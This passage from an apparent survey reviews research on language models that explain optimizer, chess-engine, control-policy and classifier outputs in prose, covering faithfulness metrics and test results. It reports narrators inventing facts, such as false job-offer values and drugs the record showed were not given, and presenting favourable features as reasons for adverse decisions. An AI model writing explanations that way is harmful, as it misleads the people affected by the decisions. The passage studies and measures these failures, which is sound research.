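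This gives the cost of the alternative but not the reason for it. To find the reason, a system can demand both the alternative and the original profit of $21,000, and then look for the requirements that clash. Specialists call the result an *irreducible infeasible subset*: a set of constraints that cannot all hold, although removing any one of them would resolve the clash. Here the set has three members:

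- at least two tonnes of varnish
- at most six drums of resin
- a profit of at least $21,000

The set does not include machine hours, and the plan with two tonnes of varnish leaves four of them unused. A narrator with this record could correctly write that varnish uses too much resin, while one with only the two profit figures might wrongly cite a shortage of machine hours.

The same technique applies when a problem has no solution. If a customer orders four tonnes of varnish a day, the factory needs eight drums of resin but has only six. It could buy two more drums or persuade the customer to accept three tonnes. OptiChat finds such repairs by relaxing chosen limits by the smallest total amount that makes the problem solvable. In one example, a user asks how far to adjust the maximum production capacities, and OptiChat answers that the user "must increase" capacity at one facility by at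 least 50 units. "Must" is too strong because the calculation allowed only capacities to change, and accepting fewer orders might also have worked.

A large problem can contain many conflicting sets, just as the loan refusal under two rules had two sufficient reasons. Resolving the conflict the narrator describes may leave another in place.

### How four systems divide the work

Most systems use the language model twice, before and after the solver runs. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, Microsoft's OptiGuide. In the paper's demonstration, a user asks what would happen if supplier 1 could not ship coffee beans to roastery 2. The language model writes a line of code that sets that shipment to zero, and a safeguard checks the code. The solver then finds a new plan, and the language model compares it with the old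 one in plain English. OptiChat works similarly but has ready-made functions for common questions, so the language model often only has to choose a function and fill in its inputs.

*Decision Information Meets Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kang et al., 2025) presents Explainable Operations Research, which also measures how much a question changes the optimization model. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa et al., 2026) presents LLMxMIP, which gives a conflicting set of constraints, instead of a second plan, to the language model that writes the explanation.

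| System | Test | Best result | What the result measures | People involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptiGuide, Li and colleagues | Five planning scenarios | 93 percent with GPT-4, or 84 percent when the examples in the prompt covered other kinds of question | Sets of related questions with every answer correct | Planners and engineers gave informal feedback |
| OptiChat, Chen and colleagues | 172 questions on 24 models | 88.9 percent with OpenAI's o3 | Correct function and inputs, or correct new optimum | 29 optimization experts wrote the questions and answers |
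| Explainable Operations Research, Zhang and colleagues | 300 questions on 30 problems | 95.3 percent with GPT-4 Turbo | Correct result from the changed model | Experts rated the explanations blind |
| LLMxMIP, Lera-Leri and colleagues | 65 pairs of explanations in each of two domains | 84 and 85 percent with GPT-4o | Share of the relevant constraints that the text mentions | A study with students is planned |

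All the language models in these tests are old by late 2026, so current ones would probably score higher. More importantly, the first three results mainly measure whether the system calculated the right thing, and they don't count false statements in the prose. Chen and colleagues report that their narrator invented nothing when it had the output of the right function, but they did not score the wording separately.

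Their results strongly support leaving specialised calculations to prepared functions. When they removed these functions and made the language models write all the code, accuracy on shadow-price questions fell from 94 percent to zero for both GPT-4.1 and o3. Prepared functions can't cover every alternative a user might suggest, so "why not" questions always needed new code, and o3's accuracy on them reached only 78 percent.

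The remaining errors can be hard to notice. Nearly half of GPT-4.1's errors were syntax errors, such as code that would not run. For o3, 65 percent were logic errors, in which the system ran normally but changed the wrong quantity or added the wrong constraint. These are harder to notice than a crash because the user gets a fluent answer to a different question. Although o3 made fewer errors overall, logic errors affected about 7 percent of its answers, compared with 3 or 4 percent for GPT-4.1.

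Li and colleagues had seen the same problem in OptiGuide, where some code ran smoothly but was completely wrong. Ambiguous questions from users can also cause it. For example, "Can we dock demand xc132 fifteen days earlier?" might mean fifteen days before today, the planned date or the deadline.

OptiGuide is nevertheless in regular use. Microsoft's planners oversee an optimizer that assigns servers to data centers and produces a new plan every hour. Before OptiGuide, one what-if question could occupy more than three operators and an on-call engineer. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) reports that a satisfactory answer could take days, and that planners can now get answers automatically. The project page for Microsoft's *OptiGuide* also describes use in production. Neither source reports how often planners notice a wrong answer.

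### Precise figures and missing alternatives

High ratings from experts don't show that an explanation is faithful. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, operations research experts gave the explanations from Explainable Operations Research an average of 9.35 out of 10, compared with 6.05 for OptiGuide's. They rated only cases in which the system had modelled the question correctly.

One published explanation describes the effect of limiting an airline to 15 aircraft of one type and 30 of another. It correctly gives the rise in cost, from $200,000 to $215,000. It then rates the impact at "around an 8" on a scale from 1 to 10, citing a calculated change of 100 in the model, a figure that comes from counting the edits needed to turn the original model into the new one.

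The number of edits is a poor measure of their effect. In the paint factory, adding a limit of ten tonnes of paint would have no effect, because the factory can't make that much anyway. Changing the six drums of resin to zero would alter only one number but stop production. The $15,000 increase comes from the solver, but the 8 looks like a measurement when nothing in the record supports it.

LLMxMIP gives the narrator more useful material. Its main example is a six-semester computing degree in which the optimizer puts the course Programming Fundamentals in semester 2. A student asks why it isn't in semester 4. The system adds the semester 4 placement as a constraint, requires a plan at least as good as the original, and finds eight degree rules that conflict with the request. Prepared templates turn each rule into a sentence, such as "Subject u is compulsory". The system then links rules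 that involve the same decisions and gives the narrator the result, which Lera-Leri and colleagues call a *graph of reasons*.

The two courses that build on Programming Fundamentals run only in spring, so a student who took it in semester 4 could not take either of them until semester 6. One of those courses must come before Operating Systems Programming, which is compulsory and runs only in autumn. After semester 6, the student would have no autumn semester left in which to take it.

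Lera-Leri and colleagues compared this method with giving the narrator the same rules in a plain list, much as TRACE-CS does for schedules. For degree plans, explanations written from the graph mentioned 84 percent of the reasons, while those written from the list mentioned 64 percent. For project schedules, the figures were 85 and 69 percent. When there were fewer than five reasons, the plain list worked as well as the graph.

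An explanation can mention every reason and still get the logic wrong. In the explanation for Programming Fundamentals, which Lera-Leri and colleagues call correct and complete, Programming Techniques and Object Oriented Programming "need to be completed" before Operating Systems Programming, but the rule requires only one of them. The recommended plan doesn't include Object Oriented Programming, so a student who believed the explanation might take an unnecessary course. The explanations are also hard to read. Those for degree plans are meant for undergraduates, but they scored about 21 on an index that estimates how many years of formal education a reader needs.

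### When "the best plan" is too strong

Several plans can share the best score. If paint earned $6,000 a tonne, the factory would earn $24,000 from three tonnes of paint and 1.5 of varnish, from four tonnes of paint and no varnish, or from any plan in between. The solver would return one of these plans, and nothing in the objective would favour it over the others.

When an alternative is as good as the solver's choice, asking why it wasn't chosen invites a false answer, because the question implies there is a reason. In the degree example, Programming Fundamentals would fit equally well in semester 3. Lera-Leri and colleagues gave a language model the plan and the course data, without the solver's analysis, and asked why the course wasn't in that semester. The model wrongly answered that this placement would violate the prerequisite timing of other courses. LLMxMIP finds no conflict in this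 case and reports that the alternative is just as good.

Solvers also stop early. Large problems with whole-number quantities can take a very long time, and some of the project schedules in the same study took nearly three hours or more. In practice, organisations often set a time limit and use the best plan found so far. The solver can usually report a bound as well, which is a value that no plan can beat. For a problem that minimises cost, the remaining uncertainty is the *gap*:

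gap = (cost of the best plan found − lower bound) / cost of the best plan found

Suppose a solver stops with a delivery plan that costs $1.03 million and a proof that no plan can cost less than $1 million. It would be accurate to say that no plan can be more than about 2.9 percent cheaper, but calling this plan the cheapest would overstate what the solver has proved.

Early stopping also affects contrastive explanations. Suppose the solver's first plan costs $1.03 million. If the solver runs again with the user's alternative and finds a plan for $1.02 million, the first plan was not the cheapest, because adding a constraint can never improve an optimum. If the second run gives $1.04 million, the narrator shouldn't write that the alternative costs $10,000 more, because a longer search might have found a cheaper version of either plan.

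### Chess engines: a score and a line of moves

Planners and game engines search for a sequence of actions and often record little more than that sequence and a score. A chess engine outputs an evaluation in hundredths of a pawn and the moves it predicts for both sides. This output doesn't name ideas such as a weak king or a threat to a bishop, so the language model explaining the move has to supply them. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) calls such engines "silent experts".

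Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, tried to extract these ideas from the engine itself. They used an older engine to find positions that scored very high or very low on concepts such as king safety. They then used these positions to identify patterns in a neural chess engine's internal calculations that corresponded to each concept. To explain a move, their system measured which concepts the move changed most and gave those to GPT-4o.

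Five experienced players judged comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's comments scored 0.36 for correctness when it worked alone, 0.43 when it was given the engine's evaluation, and 0.60 when it was also given the concepts. Comments by human players from an online forum scored 0.62. GPT-4o's unaided comments were more fluent than the human ones, at 0.84 against 0.62, despite being less correct. Adding the concepts reduced references to illegal moves or missing pieces, but not errors about long-term advantages. A concept can also be true of the position without being the engine's reason for the move.

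Newer models still make frequent mistakes without a chess engine. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had six language models comment on 325 chess moves, split the comments into small claims, and checked the claims with software. Without tools, 22 percent of GPT-5.4's checkable claims were wrong. Its error rate fell to 9.2 percent when it could consult an engine and query the board. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error rate without tools, at 10.8 percent.

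The engine improved judgements of bad moves the most. Hebbar and colleagues scored these from 0 to 100, based on both how many bad moves a model identified and how many of its criticisms were right. GPT-5.4 scored 12.5 without tools and 97.6 with them. Similarly, in Keppens's work on likelihood ratios, the narrator became reliable about the central number once another program supplied it.

The models still had difficulty choosing what to explain. Even the best combination, Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools, covered only 60.9 percent of the ideas in expert commentary, and tools made no difference to GPT-5.4's coverage. A commentary can therefore contain mostly true statements and still omit the point of the move. Asking another language model to grade the text may not catch errors. In one case, Kim and colleagues' grading method gave 4.9 out of 5 to a commentary in which two of the three main claims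 were wrong.

Some evidence suggests that such explanations help people play chess. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026), 30 university students solved puzzles with no description of the strategy, a description written by a human, or one written by o3. Both kinds of description helped, but the human-written ones helped more overall, possibly because they better explained what would happen if play departed from the main line.

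Bhaskar and colleagues developed QUEEN, which combines a small language model with the internal calculations of a chess engine. In training, the model analyses the positions after its most promising moves and merges these analyses into one explanation, which it then learns to produce directly. QUEEN has an estimated rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the chess site Lichess and far above GPT-5.6-Sol's 2071.

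QUEEN's explanations have been tested less directly. Bhaskar and colleagues use playing strength to measure the accuracy of its recommendations, puzzles to test its lines of play, and language models to grade the coherence of its prose. Strong moves show that the advice is good, but not that the stated reasons produced it. QUEEN also makes the decisions it explains, rather than explaining another system's, so its explanations raise some of the same difficulties as other models' explanations of their own answers.

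### Learned control policies

A control policy learned by trial and error chooses an action for each situation. It often leaves only a log of situations and actions, with no scores or planned moves for a narrator to use. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) summarise such logs in sentences. One of their policies tilts mobile phone antennas in a simulation. If a user asks when it will tilt an antenna upwards, the answer lists conditions such as low data throughput combined with interference "below Medium".

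Terra and colleagues use a language model to interpret the user's question and a template to write the answer. They tried three language models for writing the answer and found that the models left out information and described the data poorly.

Terra and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them back into rules and comparing the rules' choices with the policy's. With their better settings, the choices matched about 80 percent of the time across four simulated tasks. Agreement was 93.7 percent on a simple task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, and about 80 percent for the antennas. Because the antenna rules predict the wrong action about one time in five, the wording "I do this action when..." sounds more definite than it should.

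Terra and colleagues also let the rules control the antennas in place of the policy, which had earned a total reward of 11.1. Rules that matched 80 percent of the policy's actions earned 10.1. Simpler rules that matched only 70 percent earned 10.9, so the rules that described the policy less faithfully were the better substitute for it.

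## Explaining a trained model's prediction

Most trained classifiers don't provide steps to follow, so the language model explaining a prediction usually works from a table of SHAP values. Each row gives the applicant's value for one feature, whether it raised or lowered the estimate, and how much it mattered compared with the other features. Researchers can check the letter to the applicant against the table and count the mismatches, so the best measurements of language models' errors in explaining decisions come from systems of this type.

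### From a table to a story

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) set out the basic pipeline in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, and the German loan letter also followed it. They gave GPT-4 a prompt that describes the dataset, explains what SHAP values are, and states the prediction and whether it was correct. The prompt also includes a table of the person's value and SHAP value for every feature, followed by an instruction to write a "plausible, fluent story" of at most eight sentences about the features with the largest SHAP values.

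GPT-4 was asked for plausible stories and wrote them. In a survey of 66 people without training in data science, respondents found the stories convincing in 93 percent of cases. In one published story, a loan applicant who rents a home is described as living "in their own house". A reader who didn't have the table would have no reason to doubt this detail.

The stories did help people understand the record. When 68 people had to pick the best one-sentence summary of why an applicant had received a good or poor credit rating, 84 percent chose correctly with a story and 34 percent with a plot of the SHAP values.

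Martens and colleagues also tested explanations of misclassified images. One classifier had labelled a photograph of a lighthouse as a missile. To find out why, a program blurred one part of the image at a time and found that blurring a cloud changed the label. GPT-4 wrote one explanation with this result and one without it. With the result, GPT-4 suggested that the cloud looked like the trail of a missile launch. Without the result, it suggested that the lighthouse had the long shape of a missile, which sounds at least as reasonable. Across six such images, participants rated the explanation written with the result at least as convincing as their own in 75 percent of cases, and the one written without it in 67 percent. Readers' ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether a model had such a result when it wrote an explanation.

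### Value, sign and rank accuracy

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, replaced the question of whether a story convinces readers with the question of whether it matches the table. They cut the table to the four most important features and added the average value of each. They also told the narrator to make each feature's direction and importance clear, and to suggest why it might have mattered. An *extractor*, which is another language model, then turned the finished text into a structured list, and a simple program compared the list with the table. They scored three things:

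- *Value accuracy* is the share of stated feature values that match the record.
- *Sign accuracy* is the share of features for which the text gives the right direction of influence.
- *Rank accuracy* is the share of features that the text puts in the right place in the order of importance.

All three use the same formula:

accuracy = number of extracted items that match the record / number of items extracted

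*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) gives an example of a narrative with all three kinds of error, covering four features of a student's record. The narrative gives the student's score for going out with friends as 5 instead of 4, describes weekend drinking as pushing the prediction up when it pushed it down, and swaps the importance ranks of going out and past failed classes. If it states all four values and makes no other mistakes, its value accuracy and sign accuracy are both 3/4, and its rank accuracy is 2/4 because the swap puts two features in the wrong place.

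The formula ignores anything the extractor can't find, so a vague text with few specific claims can score well. It also doesn't cover the reasons a text suggests. In one story about football, many fouls hurt a team's chance of an award because people do not appreciate aggressive play. A reader can use the SHAP table to confirm the direction of influence but not the reason. *Quality Without Usefulness* warns that even a text with perfect scores can give readers false reassurance.

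Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues found that detailed instructions improved sign accuracy in the four language models they tested. It ranged from 77 to 92 percent with a short prompt and from 96 to 99 percent with a detailed prompt that contained the same data. The researchers also wrote 60 narratives themselves, with a sign accuracy of about 97 percent, so people make some errors too.

### Five narrators and 400 adverse decisions

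Van den Bulck and colleagues used these measures in a much harder test, in which every decision went against the person. They took 100 cases from each of four datasets, which covered the German loan applicants, employees in Saudi Arabia, secondary-school students in Portugal and law students in the United States. A random forest predicted which employees would leave, which school students would fail their final year and which law students would fail the bar exam. The researchers then attached hypothetical decisions to these predictions: the employer denies a promotion, the school assigns remedial classes and the law school rejects the application.

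Five language models wrote letters of up to 250 words about the three features with the largest SHAP values. The random forests never used *protected attributes*, such as sex, race, age and health. One version of the prompt disclosed these attributes to the language model, another withheld them, and a third changed one of them, for instance by labelling a woman as a man, and left everything else the same.

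The table gives the results for the version that disclosed the attributes. Its last column is calculated from the sign accuracy, assuming that the three signs in a letter are independent. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, it is 1 − 0.986³, or about 4 percent.

| Narrator | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Letters with at least one sign error, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
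| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 16% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 28% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 64% |

Errors probably cluster in the harder cases, which would lower the figures in the last column. But even if every faulty letter by GPT-4o mini had all three signs wrong, about 29 percent of its letters would still be faulty.

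The narrators were much better at copying numbers. All five stated at least 90 percent of values correctly on every dataset, and four of them always gave the right predicted probability. A reader who checked the figures in a letter from GPT-4o mini would usually find them correct, and might then trust its explanation of how they affected the decision.

Rank errors were mostly less serious. In 82 percent of them, the letter named the right three features in the wrong order, which can still matter to someone deciding what to change first.

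In 86 percent of the sign errors, the letter presented a favourable feature as a reason for the adverse decision. The two small models made this error with 51 to 59 percent of the favourable features they had to describe, compared with 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These figures also show that overall sign accuracy overstates how well a weak narrator performs. They imply that roughly 40 percent of the features in the records were favourable, so a program that ignored the SHAP values and called every feature a reason for the adverse decision would have scored about 60 percent. GPT-4o mini, which had the SHAP values in its prompt, scored 71 percent.

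### How favourable facts become reasons for refusal

Van den Bulck and colleagues read the letters behind the differences and found two patterns. In the first, the narrator follows its expectations about a subject instead of the record. Among the Saudi employees, having one to five years of work experience always lowered the predicted chance of leaving. GPT-4o mini reversed this effect in 37 of 39 letters, reasoning that more experience "correlates with stability and commitment". An employee who read this might wait several years before asking for promotion again, even though her experience had counted in her favour.

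The same pattern appears in the German data, where having no known savings, having no checking account and having a "critical" credit history each helped applicants. These three surprising facts accounted for 43 percent of the sign errors on that dataset. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80 to 94 percent of the time. In the opening loan letter, Claude explained the "critical" label by noting that over 40 percent of approved borrowers shared it. That comparison was in the prompt, so all five narrators could have used it.

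Expectations also affected how GPT-4o mini ranked the reasons for a decision. It tended to put the checking account first among the reasons for refusing a loan, whatever the account's position in the record.

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) examines language models that make predictions themselves. It compares the direction each model reports for a feature's influence with the direction indicated by SHAP values for the same model. The two often disagree, apparently because the reports follow what the feature's name suggests. A narrator can make the same mistake when explaining another model's prediction, even though its prompt contains the correct direction.

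In the second pattern, the record seems to contain no reason for the decision. In a third of the Portuguese cases, all three main features lowered the student's predicted risk of failing. This is possible because the researchers assigned remedial classes to every student with a predicted risk of at least 10 percent. If the average prediction is 20 percent and a student's favourable features lower it to 12, the student still gets the classes. An accurate letter would explain that the student's record was good but the threshold was very low.

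Ministral 14B and Mistral Large often presented the favourable features as risks. One letter to a student who had never failed a class read, "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

GPT-4o mini also sometimes changed the facts, replacing a Saudi employee's actual value with the most common value among approved employees and then basing its explanation of the decision on the invented value. In letters to some employees who had received job offers from other companies, it wrote that they "have had limited external offers" and that this might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role.

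The prompt may encourage this behaviour. It contains a statement that the decision went against the person, a request to explain why, and SHAP values for only three features. The narrator also receives the person's other details, but no information about which of them pushed the estimate up. The letters can't show what happened inside the language model, and Van den Bulck and colleagues could not identify a cause for several of the differences between groups.

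### Testing narrators with altered records

Ordinary records don't fully show whether a narrator read the SHAP table or guessed. If a student has failed several classes and the SHAP value shows that this raised the risk of failing again, a narrator that ignored the table would still get the direction right. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues therefore reversed the sign of every SHAP value and inverted the order of importance in 60 cases about football awards, student grades and German credit. A narrator that followed the altered table would have to write, for example, that scoring five goals reduced a team's chance of an award.

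They then scored the letters against the original, unaltered signs. A narrator that read the altered table perfectly would score zero, and one that relied on common sense would score highly. From the narrators' usual error rates, the researchers expected about 4 percent. The actual scores were:

- Mistral Large 2: 15 to 18 percent
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 24 to 27 percent
- GPT-4o: 29 to 31 percent
- Llama 3 70B: about 31 percent

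The narrators followed the table in at least two-thirds of cases, so they did use it. But GPT-4o got about 98 percent of signs right on ordinary records and only about 70 percent right when the record contradicted common sense. Its score on ordinary records is high partly because those records rarely contradict common sense.

The student data fit this interpretation. The narrators restored the original sign most often for the number of past failed classes. It is hard to think of why failing more classes would help someone pass, but easier to invent a reason for features such as going out with friends.

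The test probably mixes the two patterns that Van den Bulck and colleagues describe. Reversing every sign can make all the main features point away from the prediction, and the researchers do not report changing the prediction to match. A narrator might therefore have restored a sign because the feature looked odd, or to give a reason for the outcome. Reversing the sign of one minor feature at a time would separate these explanations better. The narrators tested are from 2024. The closest evidence on newer ones comes from the three surprising facts in the German data, on which even the two best narrators made more mistakes than usual.

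Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also tested whether errors could be detected from the prose using *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. When they rewrote 47 of the narrators' suggested reasons by hand to make them unreasonable, perplexity rose for all but five. They expected it to rise for letters written from altered tables too, but for some narrators it fell. Those narrators had given natural-sounding reasons for false directions. A filter for odd-sounding explanations would therefore miss many of these errors, and a human reader probably would too.

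### Why some groups get worse explanations

A narrator can treat everyone's data the same way and still mislead some groups more than others. GPT-4o mini's mistake about work experience affected anyone with one to five years of experience. Among the Saudi employees, 53 percent of the women and 26 percent of the men were in that range. Partly as a result, 37 percent of women and 70 percent of men received letters that gave the right direction for the most important feature. The gap by age was almost as large, with 34 percent for employees aged 21 to 30 and 67 percent for older ones.

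The prompts with changed labels show that experience, rather than the age label, caused the age gap. When the researchers labelled the younger employees as older, the accuracy of their letters fell only from 34 to 32 percent, and it was still far below that of the letters of employees who really were older.

The models' tendency to invent reasons similarly reduced accuracy for students in poor health. All three main features were favourable for 44 percent of these students, compared with 25 percent of students in good health. When the prompt left out health, Mistral Large's sign accuracy was 83 percent for students in poor health and 92 percent for the others. For Ministral 14B, the figures were 56 and 75 percent.

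An organisation might try to prevent such differences by leaving sex, age and health out of the prompt. This can't work when the errors come from other facts that differ between groups. Leaving them out also made one problem worse. GPT-4o mini invented values for job offers in 20 of 38 letters without the protected attributes, and in 6 of 38 with them. The reason is unclear. Its value accuracy for women also fell, from 96 percent with the attributes to 84 percent without them.

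Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 statistically significant differences in accuracy between groups or between versions of the prompt. None involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, which made too few mistakes for large differences to appear. With only 100 cases per dataset, the test could have missed small differences.

### What changes when the narrator knows someone's race, sex or health

A language model that explains decisions accurately can still write different letters for different groups. When the prompt disclosed the race of law school applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often added that race and gender had played no part in the decision. It did so for 38 percent of non-white applicants and 12 percent of white ones. When the researchers labelled the non-white applicants as white, the rate fell to 10 percent.

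The sentence is true, at least of the random forest's inputs, but it takes up space in a 250-word letter. Letters to non-white applicants covered 15 percent of the features outside the top three when the prompt disclosed race, and 28 percent when it didn't. The law school data have only three such features, so the average applicant's letter lost less than half a feature. The loss would matter more with longer records, or if the missing feature were one the applicant could change.

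A worse problem was that some of GPT-4o mini's letters to students said health had affected the outcome, even though the prompt made clear that the random forest did not use it. The letters mentioned health for 28 percent of students in poor health and 2 percent of those in good health, and nearly half of these mentions made that claim. One letter told a student that very bad health "can significantly affect your ability to focus and perform well in school". Sign accuracy does not detect this error, because health has no SHAP value to compare with the text. A student who believed the letter might think that the school had marked them down for being ill.

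Van den Bulck and colleagues also measured tone by counting positive and negative words:

net sentiment = (positive words − negative words) / (positive words + negative words)

The score ranges from −1 to 1. GPT-4.1's letters averaged 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys. When the researchers labelled the same girls as boys, the score fell to 0.36, so the label changed the tone. Scores for Mistral Large's letters to students under 17 fell from 0.42 to 0.29 when the prompt disclosed their age. These differences are modest, and nobody has tested whether applicants would notice them. The word list comes from research on product reviews and counts "risk" as negative even when the word only names what the model predicted.

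Some differences between groups are reasonable because they reflect people's records. For example, letters to law school applicants more often mentioned an undergraduate grade average when it was above that of accepted applicants, and more women had such grades. A disclaimer that appears more often because of someone's race is harder to defend.

Withholding the protected attributes removed most of the differences in content and tone but did not fix the accuracy problems. Only the two most accurate narrators, working without these attributes, showed no significant difference between groups.

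### Do better narrators solve the problem?

The table of results gives good reason to expect improvement. GPT-4o mini, which dates from July 2024, had a sign error rate of 29 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Model size also matters. The tested version of Ministral 14B is newer than GPT-4.1 but made about four times as many sign errors. Feedback can also help. He and Martens cut the number of unfaithful narratives by 90 percent when they returned detected errors to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for correction.

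Van den Bulck and colleagues worry that accurate explanations will go to the customers of organisations that can afford the best models. Cost is hardly an obstacle for a single letter: at the prices they list, a prompt of 3,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that providers charge for) and a letter of 500 would cost less than a cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Privacy is a more serious obstacle, because a bank or hospital may not want to send people's records to an outside company, and the models it can run on its own computers are often small.

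The clinical system *NEURON* predicts whether intensive care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital, and uses a smaller language model, with 14 billion parameters, to explain the predictions. The model runs locally. Ordinary code reduces what it has to work out by writing the passages that list the main factors with their values and directions, and putting them in the prompt. The language model then combines these passages with the patient's notes and a list of clinical thresholds.

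The reported gains are mostly in how the text reads. Another language model graded 30 narratives generated from the same patient data and compared them with SHAP values written as plain text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overall score was 0.558 for the SHAP text and 0.807 for the narratives. Usefulness rose from 0.502 to 0.823 and plausibility from 0.707 to 0.852, but faithfulness rose only from 0.753 to 0.761, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

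A separate check measured the share of required factors that appeared in the narrative with the right name, value and direction. The average was 72 percent, even though code had supplied all three. The check itself may explain part of the shortfall, because it compared each narrative with SHAP values the system had recalculated, which differed slightly from those in the prompt.

The system's developers also report that the narrator added outside information despite explicit rules against it. Hallucinations were more frequent when they tried a 4-billion-parameter model. In some runs, this model wrote that the patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support the heart, even though the record had a zero for both and the prompt explained that zero meant not received.

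## How an accurate summary can still mislead

A letter can correctly state every value, direction and rank in the record and still leave its reader with a false belief. The record may misdescribe how the system made its decision, or the system may be wrong about the case. The letter's wording can also present a statistical pattern as a cause, or hide how uncertain the system was.

### Two records of the same decision

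Suppose a lender's model estimates higher risk for longer loans, but only up to 36 months, after which extra length makes no difference. An applicant asks for 48 months. *Attribution methods*, such as SHAP, divide a prediction among the input features. One such method changes the loan length slightly, to 47 or 49 months, and shows no effect. Another compares 48 months with an average of 20 months and shows a large effect. Both results are right about the model, but they would lead to different letters to the applicant.

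*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, puts the median correlation in that study between two rankings of the same prediction's features below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) traces disagreements between methods to choices in how they are set up. It shows that eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all fit a simple function to the model around the case being explained, and differ only in which surrounding cases they use and how they measure the fit.

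Two versions of SHAP can also give different results for the same decision. To calculate a SHAP value, a program has to estimate what the model would predict without a feature. It can replace the missing feature with values from applicants chosen at random, or only from applicants who match this one on the remaining features.

Suppose a model looks only at missed payments. It gives a risk of 0.60 to applicants who have missed one and 0.20 to everyone else. Half of the applicants have missed a payment, so the average is 0.40. All of those applicants happen to hold a basic bank account, and nobody else does. For an applicant who has missed a payment, the two versions give these SHAP values:

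| How the program fills the gap | Missed payment | Basic account |
|---|---|---|
| Values from random applicants | +0.20 | 0 |
| Values from matching applicants | +0.10 | +0.10 |

When the program uses matching applicants, knowing about the basic account is enough to infer the missed payment, so the account gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) discusses this weakness. A letter that gave both reasons equal weight would match the record, but the applicant might switch accounts without changing the decision. Random values avoid this problem, but they make the program test applicants who do not exist in the data, such as someone with a missed payment and a standard account. The model's output for such people may mean little.

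Sarpong and Commey explain that the two versions agree in general only when the features are statistically independent, which financial details rarely are. They want anyone who publishes such values to state the assumptions behind them, which a narrator that receives only the values cannot do. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites evidence that even data scientists lack a clear idea of what these values show.

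### Accurate explanations of wrong decisions

Van den Bulck and colleagues set a low threshold for refusing loans in a German dataset so that they would have enough refusals to study. Their model refused 134 of 200 test applicants. Only about 30 percent of the people in the dataset were bad risks, so more than half of the refused applicants were probably good risks. A letter that faithfully explained the model's decision to one of them would still list reasons that looked sensible.

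In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues tested whether narratives help readers judge when to trust a prediction. Their forecasting model predicts a French household's electricity use for the coming week from the household's use in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. For each of 60 test weeks, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a narrative of up to 200 words, using the forecast, the SHAP values and figures for the forecasting model's past accuracy. The same two language models then stood in for readers, with a prompt that gave them a limited background in machine learning. They made 2,730 judgments across five tasks and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5.

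The table gives the share of correct answers. The stand-in readers had the inputs, forecast and SHAP values whether or not they had a narrative.

| Task | Without narrative | With narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether the forecast's error is small, medium, large or very large | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, with a control that uses another week's narrative | 45.0% | 47.9% (45.8% with the wrong week's) |
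| Predict how the forecast moves when three inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge the size of the error after studying five earlier weeks, with or without narratives | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Judge whether a forecast is reliable: normal inputs | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Judge whether a forecast is reliable: corrupted inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Narratives made no statistically significant difference to accuracy on any of the first four tasks, but this is weaker evidence against them than it seems. A reader who always answered "medium" would have judged the size of the error correctly about 48 percent of the time in the first two tasks and 45 percent in the fourth. The stand-in readers did worse than that with or without a narrative, so these tasks may have been too hard for any explanation to help. SHAP values show what moved a forecast, which is little help in guessing how far off it is. The estimates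 are also too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

Lukassen and colleagues swapped narratives to test whether readers respond to an explanation's content or merely to its presence. Average confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with one about a different week. Their published sample narrative quotes the forecast and several SHAP values, so a swapped narrative would often have contradicted the figures beside it, yet average confidence was no lower than without a narrative.

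These increases are small, and the one for swapped narratives narrowly missed statistical significance. They are also averages over two models that responded differently. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose from 3.62 to 3.90 with the right narrative but only to 3.71 with the wrong one. GPT-4o's stayed at 4.00 with the right narrative and rose to 4.09 with the wrong one.

### How a corrupted input comes to make sense

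The clearest effect came from the corrupted inputs. Lukassen and colleagues replaced the household's past consumption with figures that were far too low in the colder months and far too high in the warmer ones. They then ran the forecasting model and SHAP again and generated new narratives. For a week in January, the process might go like this:

1. The input for the previous week is about 51 kilowatt-hours (kWh), a fifth below the lowest weekly figure in the data. The household actually used much more.
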